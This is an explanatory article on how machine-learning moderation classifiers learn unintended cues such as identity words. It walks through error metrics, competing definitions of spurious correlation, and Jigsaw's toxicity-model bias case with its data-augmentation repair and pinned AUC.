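# How learned systems pick up unintended patterns from data, with content moderation as the main case

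## How automated moderation systems learn and decide

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules, and removing or restricting whatever breaks them. Large platforms do most of this work with software, much of it built with machine learning. Engineers collect posts that people have already judged and use a training procedure to adjust a program until its output agrees with those judgments, rather than writing the decision rules themselves.

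A program built this way learns to use whatever in the examples helps predict the judgment. Often this is something its makers had in mind, such as a threat or an insult, but sometimes it is something that merely tends to appear in the same posts, such as the name of a minority, the spelling of a dialect or the length of a comment. One early classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. An unintended pattern is a regularity that a model uses but that its makers did not mean it to use. Such patterns occur wherever systems learn from data, but moderation is a good place to study them because it involves hundreds of millions of decisions a year, and European law requires the largest platforms to publish figures on them.

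### One comment, from policy to appeal

Suppose somebody writes "you people are vermin" under a news story. The process that decides what happens to this comment began long before, when a policy team wrote a rule against hateful conduct. The rule being enforced is nearly always the platform's own. By the European Commission's count, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 were based on platforms' terms and conditions rather than on reports of illegal content. *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (Winder, Marsden and Rotundo, 2023), a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom that drew on interviews with platforms and vendors, reported that companies struggle to write policies that define a specific harm precisely.

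People then apply the rule to real posts. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how reviewers mark which policy an item violates, and a model learns from these labels. Winder and colleagues found that large platforms often take training examples from a filtered part of the live stream of posts, and that staff also label items the existing model classifies with low confidence. Some platforms derive labels from metadata such as the number of likes, which need not be related to a post's content.

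Training turns the labelled posts into a scoring rule. The model converts the words of a post into numbers, combines them by means of adjustable weights, and produces a score *p* between 0 and 1. Let *y* be 1 if the reviewer marked the post as violating and 0 if not. A standard measure of the gap between score and label is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

For a violating post, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. The training procedure averages the loss over a batch of posts, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the average, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the score and the label, not on the reviewer's reason for choosing that label. If "vermin" and the name of an ethnic group both occur mostly in posts labelled hateful,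 then putting weight on either word lowers the loss.

When the new comment arrives, the model gives it a score, and a threshold turns the score into an action. To use invented numbers, a platform might remove everything above 0.95, send scores between 0.7 and 0.95 to a reviewer and leave the rest alone. This arrangement is common. Winder and colleagues, for example, describe "business logic" for choosing between review and automatic blocking. Facebook can also demote a comment, which leaves it up but shows it to fewer people. These steps can happen before publication, or afterwards when other users or the software flag the comment.

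Before Meta lets a new model act, it runs the model silently, logs what the model would have done, and has reviewers check those decisions against current posts.

If Facebook removes the comment, its author can ask for another review. In the first half of 2025, the median time to decide such complaints was 0.9 hours across Facebook and Instagram. The person who reported the comment can also appeal if Facebook leaves it up. Meta uses reviewers' labelling decisions to train and refine its models.

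### Matching, classifiers and language models

The simplest automated moderation tool is matching, which involves no learning. Ofcom's *Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (2019) describes hash matching, in which software computes a fingerprint of an image and compares it with a database of known harmful images, and keyword filtering, which flags certain words. Meta matches exact and near-identical copies of links, text, images, audio and video. A matching system cannot pick up an unintended pattern from data, because it only checks content against a list. It can still repeat a human mistake at scale, since one wrong entry affects every copy of that content. Meta says that it reviews an entry again when the signals around it look abnormal.

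A classifier trained on labels works in the way just described. Unlike a list, it can catch violations that nobody has seen before, because it applies patterns learned from old posts to new ones. This also creates the risk, since some of those patterns may be unintended.

The newest tool is a large language model that receives the policy in words. Developers first train such a model to predict text, on an enormous quantity of it, and then tune it with further examples of good answers. A moderator can hand it the rule and the comment together and ask whether the one breaks the other. Changing the policy then means rewriting a paragraph, with no need to collect thousands of new labels. But the model's reading of "vermin", or of the policy itself, still rests on associations that it acquired in training. It learned from examples too, only earlier, and mostly from examples that the platform did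 not choose. (The line between the two learned tools is also blurred in practice, since a company can train a language model further on its own reviewers' labels.)

Meta is moving toward using large language models for moderation. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it announced a transition to more advanced models "over the next few years", citing a test in which large language models detected celebrity impersonations better than its existing automation and human reviewers did. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it said deployment had begun. A few months later, in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), it credited language models with reducing the share of Facebook views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. These are a company's claims about its own product, and celebrity impersonation is much easier to define than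 hate speech.

### How much platforms automate

The best public figures come from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms report on their moderation twice a year. On Facebook in the EU, software alone made 19.3 million of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary (unpaid) content in the first half of 2025, or 81%. Spam accounts for much of that. Without it the share is about 66%, and it varies enormously with the kind of rule:

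| Facebook, EU, January–June 2025 | Removals | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |

When the meaning of a post depends on who is speaking to whom, people still make most removals. Hateful conduct falls in the middle, with about 453,000 automated removals in six months. Meta's table does not separate removals made by matching from those made by learned models, so these numbers are the most decisions that could rest on an unintended pattern.

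TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026), a trade publication that summarised the company's filing. The same report put TikTok's EU moderation staff at 3,738, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Meta's fell from about 7,700 in March to roughly 5,900, the trade newsletter Shopifreaks (2026) reported in August. Ofcom's 2019 study judged that effective moderation could not be fully automated and that people would have to review highly contextual posts for the foreseeable future, and people do still review some of them.

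These percentages show a clear direction, but an exact ranking of platforms based on them would mean little. Platforms began to use a common template only with the reports due in early 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026), and the template has not settled what counts as automated. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with 630 million records that the same platforms had sent to a central EU database. TikTok marked 91% of its records as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its records as free of automation, yet it typically acted on the same day the content was posted, which Trujillo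 and colleagues call implausible.

### Counting the errors

A moderation system can make two kinds of errors. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of violating posts that it misses. Platforms also report recall, the share of violating posts that the system catches, which equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged posts that actually broke the rules.

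The difference matters because violations are rare. If 0.5% of 1,000,000 posts break the rules, a classifier that catches 90% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 4,500 posts correctly and 9,950 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Acceptable posts | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |

Precision is 4,500 / 14,450, or about 31%. More than two in three flags are mistakes, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one acceptable post in a hundred, because there are 199 acceptable posts for every violating one. The 0.5% violation rate is plausible. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, though the share of videos removed only roughly approximates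 the share that break the rules.

Meta puts its precision far higher, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Those figures cover all removals, including those that people made. To reach 91% while still catching 4,500 violations, the classifier in the example could wrongly flag only about 445 posts, or about one in every 2,200 acceptable posts. Platforms reach this precision partly by raising the threshold, which lets more violations through, and partly by sending doubtful cases to reviewers.

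Accuracy, the share of all posts that the system gets right, is close to useless here. The classifier in the example is 98.96% accurate, but a program that never flags anything would score 99.5%. High accuracy also appears alongside much lower recall in the real reports that Trujillo and colleagues collected. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 and a recall of 0.0015 for its moderation of user content, and Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52. The platforms calculated these numbers themselves, and recall depends on an estimate of the violations they missed.

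Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on any one threshold. They plot the share of violating posts caught against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and take the area under it (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen violating post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, counting ties as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The AUC stays the same however rare violations are, which makes it convenient for comparing models but misleading about how a model will perform in use. The classifier above supplies one point on such a curve, and connecting that point to the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of about 0.945, which looks excellent even though two-thirds of the classifier's flags are wrong.

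Once a system is running, appeals provide further but lopsided evidence. Meta reports that it later restored 4.1% of what its automation acted on across Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook content, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1%. Meta warns that some restored items were not errors and that some errors never lead to a restoration. Reversals are common among decisions that users contest. The European Commission counts 165 million appeals inside platforms since the law took effect, 30% of them successful.

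Missed violations are less likely to be recorded, since someone must first report the post and then object when it stays up. Facebook removed content after about 10% of the 1.9 million such complaints about ordinary content in the first half of 2025. Euronews (2026) reported that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes under the same law, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. People choose which cases to take that far, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about posts in general.

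### Why a good test score does not reveal the cue

Any of these averages can hide where the errors fall. Suppose that 20,000 of the acceptable posts in the example mention one minority, and that the classifier wrongly flags 10% of them. If it wrongly flags about 0.8% of the other acceptable posts, the overall false positive rate is still 1%, but people who write about that minority face a rate ten times as high.

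Splitting the errors by group would expose this if someone knew which groups to look at, but the standard test of a classifier does not identify them. Engineers set aside some of the labelled posts before training and test the finished model on them. A good score on this held-out data shows that the model has done more than memorise its examples, but it does not show which cue, that is, which property of the posts, the model relies on.

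In a hypothetical set of 10,000 held-out posts, the name of a certain group appears in nearly every abusive post and hardly any acceptable one, so the name and the label agree in 9,800 cases. A model that flags all posts containing the name and no others is 98% accurate. A model that responds to the abuse itself and makes 200 mistakes unrelated to the name is also 98% accurate. On 1,000 harmless posts that contain the name, the first model gets every one wrong, and the second gets about 20 wrong if its error rate holds.

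The held-out set could not separate the two models because it contained so few posts of this kind. The same scarcity in the training data had made the name a useful cue. A larger test set from the same source would only confirm the tie with a smaller margin of error, and precision and AUC computed on the same posts could not separate the models either. Meta's silent trial runs use current posts, which helps if language or behaviour has changed since training. But if the name is still associated with abuse in the same proportions, the two models will tie again.

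## What makes a learned pattern spurious or unintended

A classifier that flags every post containing a group's name can get the same test score as one that responds to abuse, so faulting the first one's rule requires a standard other than the score. One such standard comes from statistics, where a correlation is spurious if neither thing affects the other and the two go together by chance or because something else drives both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. Lighting up the night would not change the tides, but someone could predict the tides fairly well by measuring moonlight. A correlation can therefore be spurious in the statistical sense and still be a good basis for prediction.

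### How researchers use the word

Machine learning researchers rarely use the statistician's sense of "spurious". Bell and Wang searched the Semantic Scholar database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers. They screened a random 200, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Both read these 65 papers and compared notes to develop a set of categories. They then applied the categories to the other 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant, for a final sample of 287.

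| Why the correlation counts as spurious | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Relying on it does harm | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

A paper can appear in several rows. The two researchers relied on their own judgement to code the papers, and many papers never define the word, so some of the counts reflect why a correlation was considered a problem rather than how the word was defined. Even so, they coded very few papers, 12 out of 287, as using the textbook sense. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) likewise notes that the field has no unified, formal definition of a shortcut feature.

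Each of the four popular senses leaves something unspecified. No correlation survives every possible change in the data, so "does not generalise" means little until researchers specify the new data, which Bell and Wang found they rarely do. Relevance depends on how narrowly the task is defined. For example, a standard image collection includes a photograph of a person holding up a fish, and only the fish is relevant for the purposes of that collection. People differ in how they see and judge things, so "as a human would" is unclear unless researchers specify which human.

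In the harm sense, even a true correlation can be spurious. Bell and Wang point out that online abuse falls heavily on minorities. Mentions of a minority are therefore a stable sign of toxicity, but a model that uses this sign will penalise harmless mentions.

### Changing only the cue

The causal sense is rare, but it has the most exact formulation. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from a practice many engineers already follow, changing a model's input to see how the output changes. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review should not change a tool's rating of the review's sentiment.

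Let *X* be the text, *f* the model, and *Z* the property that should not matter, here the cuisine. Write *X*(*z*) for the text as it would have been if *Z* had taken the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. The model is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′

with exceptions only for cases of probability zero.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, had already applied a narrower test of this kind to toxicity classifiers. They swapped one identity word for another and required the two scores to differ by no more than a small tolerance. Their baseline model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

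Equal scores are not always right, though. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a model that had to score them equally would either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric. As a rough workaround, they concentrated on comments people had labelled non-toxic, reasoning that most swaps in a harmless comment leave it harmless. Someone still has to decide which pairs deserve equal treatment, because the definition does not specify them.

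Nobody can fully check the definition against data either. It is easy to swap a word in a comment, but nobody has the comment that the same person would have written in another dialect or about another group. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant model must meet in ordinary data, though a model can meet them and still not be invariant. The right condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Suppose the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and *Z* is linked to the label only through some hidden common cause. The model's scores should then have the same distribution for every value of *Z*. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, the scores need only have the same distribution for every value of *Z* among examples that share a label.

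Moderation looks like the first situation, since a reviewer reads a comment and then labels it, but the derivation also assumes that the rest of the text is statistically independent of *Z*. That assumption fails here because people who attack a group tend to name it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 comments naming a certain group are abusive, compared with 50 of 1,000 other comments. A classifier that made no mistakes would flag 30% of the first set and 5% of the second. Its scores would depend on whether the name was present, even if swapping the name never changed its answer. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their method discards more information than it needs to.

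The causal sense is connected to the more common worry that a pattern will fail on new data. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues trained models to predict whether readers had found Amazon reviews helpful, and arranged the training data so that positive sentiment and helpfulness agreed only 30% of the time. An ordinary model learned to rely on this relationship. When they raised the agreement to 80% in the test data, the model did worse than guessing.

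A dependence can still be spurious in one sense but not the other. For example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful as a result. A model that is invariant to sentiment must ignore this effect of sentiment on helpfulness, even if it holds everywhere. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide, for each application, whether a given dependence is spurious.

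### Whether any single word may predict the label

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a much broader definition for tasks that require a machine to understand language.

1. The meaning of a text lies in how its words combine. Negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse what almost any word contributes.
2. A competent reader knows this, and does not decide what a text means from one word alone.
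3. In data that properly tests understanding, then, no single word should carry information about the label. With two labels, the probability of each label given any one word should be exactly 0.5.
4. Where a real dataset departs from 0.5, the departure reflects how people choose words or collect examples. So every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

The obvious objection is that the word "amazing" in a film review surely does indicate that the writer liked the film. Gardner and colleagues accept this, and agree that using the word is helpful if the goal is to classify reviews accurately. They object that a model can get the answer this way without understanding how people express sentiment. Their concession greatly weakens their argument when it is applied to moderation, because a platform wants correct decisions and does not need its classifier to show that it understands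 English.

They also show how hard it is to avoid such correlations. Suppose a word occurs equally often with both labels, but the people who assemble the dataset discard a fraction *r* of the negative examples that contain it. The positive share of the remaining examples is

1 / (2 − *r*)

If they discard half, the word now goes with the positive label two times out of three. Collecting more data in the same way only pins down the two-thirds more precisely. To find such words, Gardner and colleagues compute

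*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

where *p̂* is the observed share of one label among *n* occurrences of the word and *p*₀ is the share expected without bias. A word with a share of 0.55 where 0.5 is expected has a *z* of 1 after 100 occurrences, which could easily be chance, and a *z* of 10 after 10,000. Bigger datasets therefore contain more correlations that pass the test.

Models do pick up these patterns. One of the datasets contains pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words in place of sentences. The words most strongly associated with a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least associated words did. The researchers caution that one-word inputs are unnatural.

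Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that a word's correlation with the label and its influence on the label can each exist without the other. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then correlates with positive sentiment but does not influence it, since changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the sentiment the same.

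A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. If positive sentences are split evenly between "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious", then "delicious" appears equally often with both labels, and so does "wasn't". By Gardner and colleagues' standard neither word is spurious, because neither is correlated with the label, but changing either one flips the meaning of the sentence. Counting words and labels cannot separate "pizza" from "amazing", because the difference is whether changing the word would change the label. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be usefully defined without knowledge of the task, and that the correlations most worth removing are those where changing the word would not change the label.

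Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extend the argument about single words to longer phrases and find that it would rule out every pattern a model could learn. Their toy dataset has four examples, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative examples. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. By the same reasoning, pairs of words are spurious too, and so are longer combinations. But if every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the data contains nothing to learn. They also doubt that such balancing is desirable, because people leave most of their meaning unstated and readers fill it in with defaults, for example that somebody who receives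 a gift is happy.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) offers the most useful refinement for moderation, which is to describe a cue by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the cue would change the label, in examples that have both the cue and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue would produce the label, in examples that have neither.

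A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because neither adding nor removing it changes whether the reviewer liked the film. The word "not" can be necessary without being sufficient. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a claim that the differential adds up over time, and without the "not" nobody could tell whether the sentence contradicts the claim. But adding "not" to some other sentence often doesn't produce a contradiction.

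Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, and concede that on a strict reading this definition makes every word at least slightly spurious. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies how concepts appear inside neural networks, instead calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. The word "not" would be spurious under the first definition and acceptable under the second.

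The two kinds of cue also need different tests. For a director's name, the tester only has to swap the name and check that the prediction does not change. For a cue that matters, the tester has to keep the cue and vary the text around it, so the result depends on the text chosen. Joshi and colleagues tested one language model on pairs of sentences in which the second shares most of its words with the first but does not follow from it. The model got 56% right on one set of such pairs and 94% on another.

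### Four cues under every definition

Consider a rule against abusive comments and four cues that correlate with violations: the word "gay", a slur, the length of a comment, and the age of the account that posted it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found that "gay" was over-represented in toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages and that toxic comments tended to be shorter. For account age, assume that new accounts post more than their share of abuse. The verdicts below come from applying the definitions, and some are debatable.

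| Reason to call the cue spurious | "Gay" | A slur | Length | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is correlated with the label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is irrelevant to the rule | Usually | No | Yes | Yes |
| It fails on new data | In some communities | In some communities | On services where people write differently | Once abusers use old accounts |
| A person would not use it | Usually | No | Yes | Not if reviewers can see the account |
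| Relying on it does harm | Yes | Sometimes | Little | To newcomers |
| Changing it alone leaves the label as it was | Usually | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Adding it would not produce the label | Usually | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

The definition in the top row counts every pattern as spurious. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses a similar definition, in which a spurious correlation is any pair of label and attribute where the attribute changes the probability of the label. The definition can be this broad because it only identifies candidates, and *UNMASK* then tests separately which of them the trained model relies on.

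Slurs are the clearest example of a cue that is relevant but not enough to determine whether a post is abusive. A classifier that ignored them would miss much abuse, but relying on them alone would lead it to remove complaints that quote abuse the writer received, or posts by people who have reclaimed the word.

For the word "gay", the most popular definition conflicts with the moral one. On a site where most mentions of gay people come from attackers, the word will keep predicting abuse in new comments for as long as that remains true. This gives no reason to object to someone who cares only about generalisation, but someone who cares about harm has a strong reason. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a newer definition that may be more lenient, under which a correlation is spurious if it is surprising given a language model's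 earlier training on general text. If that text came from the web, it probably included plenty of abuse aimed at gay people, so the link might not count as surprising.

Comment length seems easy to classify as a spurious sign of abuse, since being short doesn't make a comment abusive and adding unrelated sentences to an insult doesn't excuse it. But length is hard to change on its own, because shortening a comment means deleting words, which may include the insult.

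Under the causal definition, the age of an account is a spurious cue for abuse, because making the account older would not make an abusive comment acceptable. But a person who intends to cause trouble may both open a new account and post abuse from it, and a human reviewer who could see the account's history might well consider it. Whether the cue is spurious also depends on the rule being enforced. If the platform is looking for people who evade bans by opening new accounts, the account's age is relevant evidence.

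### Other explanations for a wrong decision

"Spurious" and "unintended" mean different things. A classifier may learn that a new misspelling is an insult before the policy team has heard of it, and that pattern is useful even though nobody intended it. If an engineer deliberately gives a model account age as an input, the resulting pattern is intended, whether or not it is spurious.

The makers' intentions can be hard to establish. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to write down, which is why people use machine learning. There is then no full specification to compare the model against.

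A wrong decision also does not prove by itself that a model has learned an unintended pattern. If a platform removes the comment "My mosque is holding an open day on Saturday", its classifier may have learned to treat "mosque" as a sign of abuse, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

Reviewers sometimes press the wrong button, which adds random errors to the labels. Suppose they flip 5% of labels regardless of content. If 80% of the comments containing a word are abusive, 77% will be labeled abusive, and if 10% are abusive, 14% will be. The labels become less informative, but words still rank in the same order by how often their comments are labeled abusive, and with enough data no new cue emerges. If reviewers make more mistakes on comments about mosques than on other comments, the errors are no longer random and the model can learn them.

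A model may also overfit to noise. For example, a few abusive training comments might happen to contain "Saturday", and the model memorised the coincidence. According to Geirhos and colleagues, an overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new data from the same source, whereas a shortcut works on both and fails when the conditions change.

In Geirhos and colleagues' demonstration, a small network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but fell to random guessing when the researchers controlled for location, because it had learned to use location. Researchers do not use the terms "overfitting" and "shortcut" consistently. Dixon and colleagues attribute the high scores for "gay" to overfitting, but their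 model still did well on held-out comments from the same source, so Geirhos and colleagues' scheme would class the pattern as a shortcut.

The removal could also be a deliberate policy. After an attack on a mosque, a platform might take down every comment that mentions a mosque until a person has checked it. People may reasonably object to such a rule, but retraining the classifier would not change it.

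Or the software may be faulty. Somebody could have typed 0.095 instead of 0.95 as the threshold for removal, or the program could have attached another comment's score to this one. An engineer can check this by running the comment through the model again and comparing the score with what the system did. If the model gives the comment a score of 0.1, the score is reasonable and the mistake is in the code around the model.

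### A biased model and an unfair use

Dixon and colleagues also distinguish a fault in a model from the harm that follows from it. Every toxicity model is biased in one sense, because it is designed to score toxic comments higher than others. They call a bias unintended if the model performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. They use "unfairness" to mean a possible negative effect on society, especially when different people are treated differently.

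This definition of bias compares error rates across groups of comments, so it can disagree with a test that swaps identity words. Garg and colleagues point out that a model may classify every real comment containing these words correctly and still give different answers when the words are swapped. It may also give identical answers to every swapped pair but make far more mistakes in the contexts where one of the words usually appears.

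To separate bias from unfairness, Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold, whether or not it is toxic. If a website removes every comment above the threshold, people will find it harder to discuss subjects in which the word naturally comes up, which is unfair to them. If moderators review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may be published sooner than the rest, which is unfair to the other commenters. If moderators review comments in groups and publish each group together, the order makes no difference, and the bias may not be unfair to any commenter. Because the builders of a model often cannot know how others will use it, Dixon and colleagues chose to measure and reduce the bias in the model itself, expecting this to improve fairness across many uses.

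## Identity words learned as signs of abuse

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools against online abuse, tried to repair one of the first classifiers documented to have learned identity words as signs of abuse. The model was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or non-toxic, with "toxic" meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave the discussion. The model was a convolutional neural network, which learns which short runs of words help predict the label.

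### How "gay" came to predict toxicity

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Dixon and colleagues do not give the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic, but their figures are enough to estimate it. In their test set, which came from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. With that as the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

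About 58% of the comments containing the word were toxic. The odds of toxicity were about 0.106 for comments in general (0.096 / 0.904) and 1.36 for comments with the word (0.576 / 0.424), or about 13 times as high. The 58% and the factor of 13 are calculated from the paper's figures, not reported in the paper. If "3%" is rounded from a value between 2.5% and 3.5%, the share of toxic comments lies between 48% and 67%.

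The same calculation gives very different results for other words:

| Word | In toxic comments | In all comments | Estimated toxic share | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% | 13 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | 9 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% | 6 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% | 2 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% | 0.6 |

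(The last row rests on very little, since 0.02% of the toxic comments is two or three comments.)

Training with cross-entropy loss pushes a model's scores towards the proportions in such a table. If a model's only information was that a comment contained "gay", a score of 0.58 would give the lowest average loss. "I am a gay man" is close to this case, because its other words are poor evidence either way. The network could in principle use context, but by the same estimate the training data held only about 270 non-toxic comments with the word, so the model was rarely penalised for ignoring context.

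The raters had not made a mistake. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page for developers about the same episode, recounts that Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels for accuracy and that users found the problem anyway. A second audit showed that most comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic, and that these labels were correct. "Most" is more than the Wikipedia figures support, since only "gay" gets past half in the table above, and perhaps the audit covered other data. Either way, a skewed sample was enough to produce the pattern without any error in the labels. (Raters can add a bias of their own, for instance when they judge a dialect they do not speak, which is the subject of the next section.)

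### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues repaired the model by adding non-toxic texts containing each of the most skewed words until the word's toxic share matched that of the whole dataset. Harmless comments with these words were scarce, so they used sentences from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic. Raters checked 1,000 of these sentences and judged 99.5% of them non-toxic. The team added 4,620 texts in total, and by the estimate above, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200.

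They also matched the added texts by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. If all the added texts had been long, the model could have learned that "gay" is harmless in long comments but still treated it as toxic in short ones.

More training data can improve a model whatever it contains, so the team trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen texts from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times. For the test they wrote templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", and filled the gaps with about 50 identity terms. This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic, in which every term appeared in the same sentences. They then compared the false positive rate for each term *t* with the overall rate:

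false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|, summed over all terms *t*

The sum is zero if the model treats all the terms alike. Computing the same sum with false negative rates shows whether the model misses abuse more often for some terms than others.

| Version of the model | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC on the templates | AUC on ordinary comments |
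|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Random additions | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| Targeted additions | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

The targeted additions cut the first measure by 29%, and the random ones did not help. The sum of 74 presumably covers all ten training runs, because 50 differences of at most 1 cannot add up to more than 50. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11, which is an improvement, but most of the gap remained.

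The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 before the repair to 0.959 after. Dixon and colleagues present this as a good result because the repair did not damage the model. However, this test would not have revealed the fault or the repair, because only one in 200 comments contains "gay".

The equality difference measures how much error rates vary between terms, not how high they are, so a model that wrongly flagged 90% of harmless sentences for every term would score zero, the best possible result. The repair also works only for the words that someone thought to list. Later methods, which are compared in a later section, change the training procedure instead of the data.

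### The trouble with pinned AUC

Many websites set no threshold and use the scores to sort comments for review, so Dixon and colleagues also wanted a measure based on AUC. Computing the AUC separately for each group does not show whether a model scores one group's comments too high. They simulated a model that inflates the scores of all comments containing "short", toxic or not. Among those comments, the toxic ones still ranked above the harmless ones, and the AUC was 0.93 for "short", "average" and "tall" alike. The bias appears only when comments from different groups are ranked together, because harmless comments with "short" then outrank toxic comments with "tall".

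Their solution, pinned AUC, mixes equal numbers of comments from one group and from the whole dataset, then computes the AUC on that mixture. In the simulation, it was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two.

The same five researchers and a colleague later criticized pinned AUC in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). Their analysis starts from the pairs of comments, one toxic and one harmless, that an AUC compares. In the pinned mixture, each comment in a pair can come from the group or the background, so there are four kinds of pairs. Pinned AUC is the average of the AUCs for these four kinds, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. If half the comments in the group and half in the background are toxic, each kind gets a quarter of the weight.

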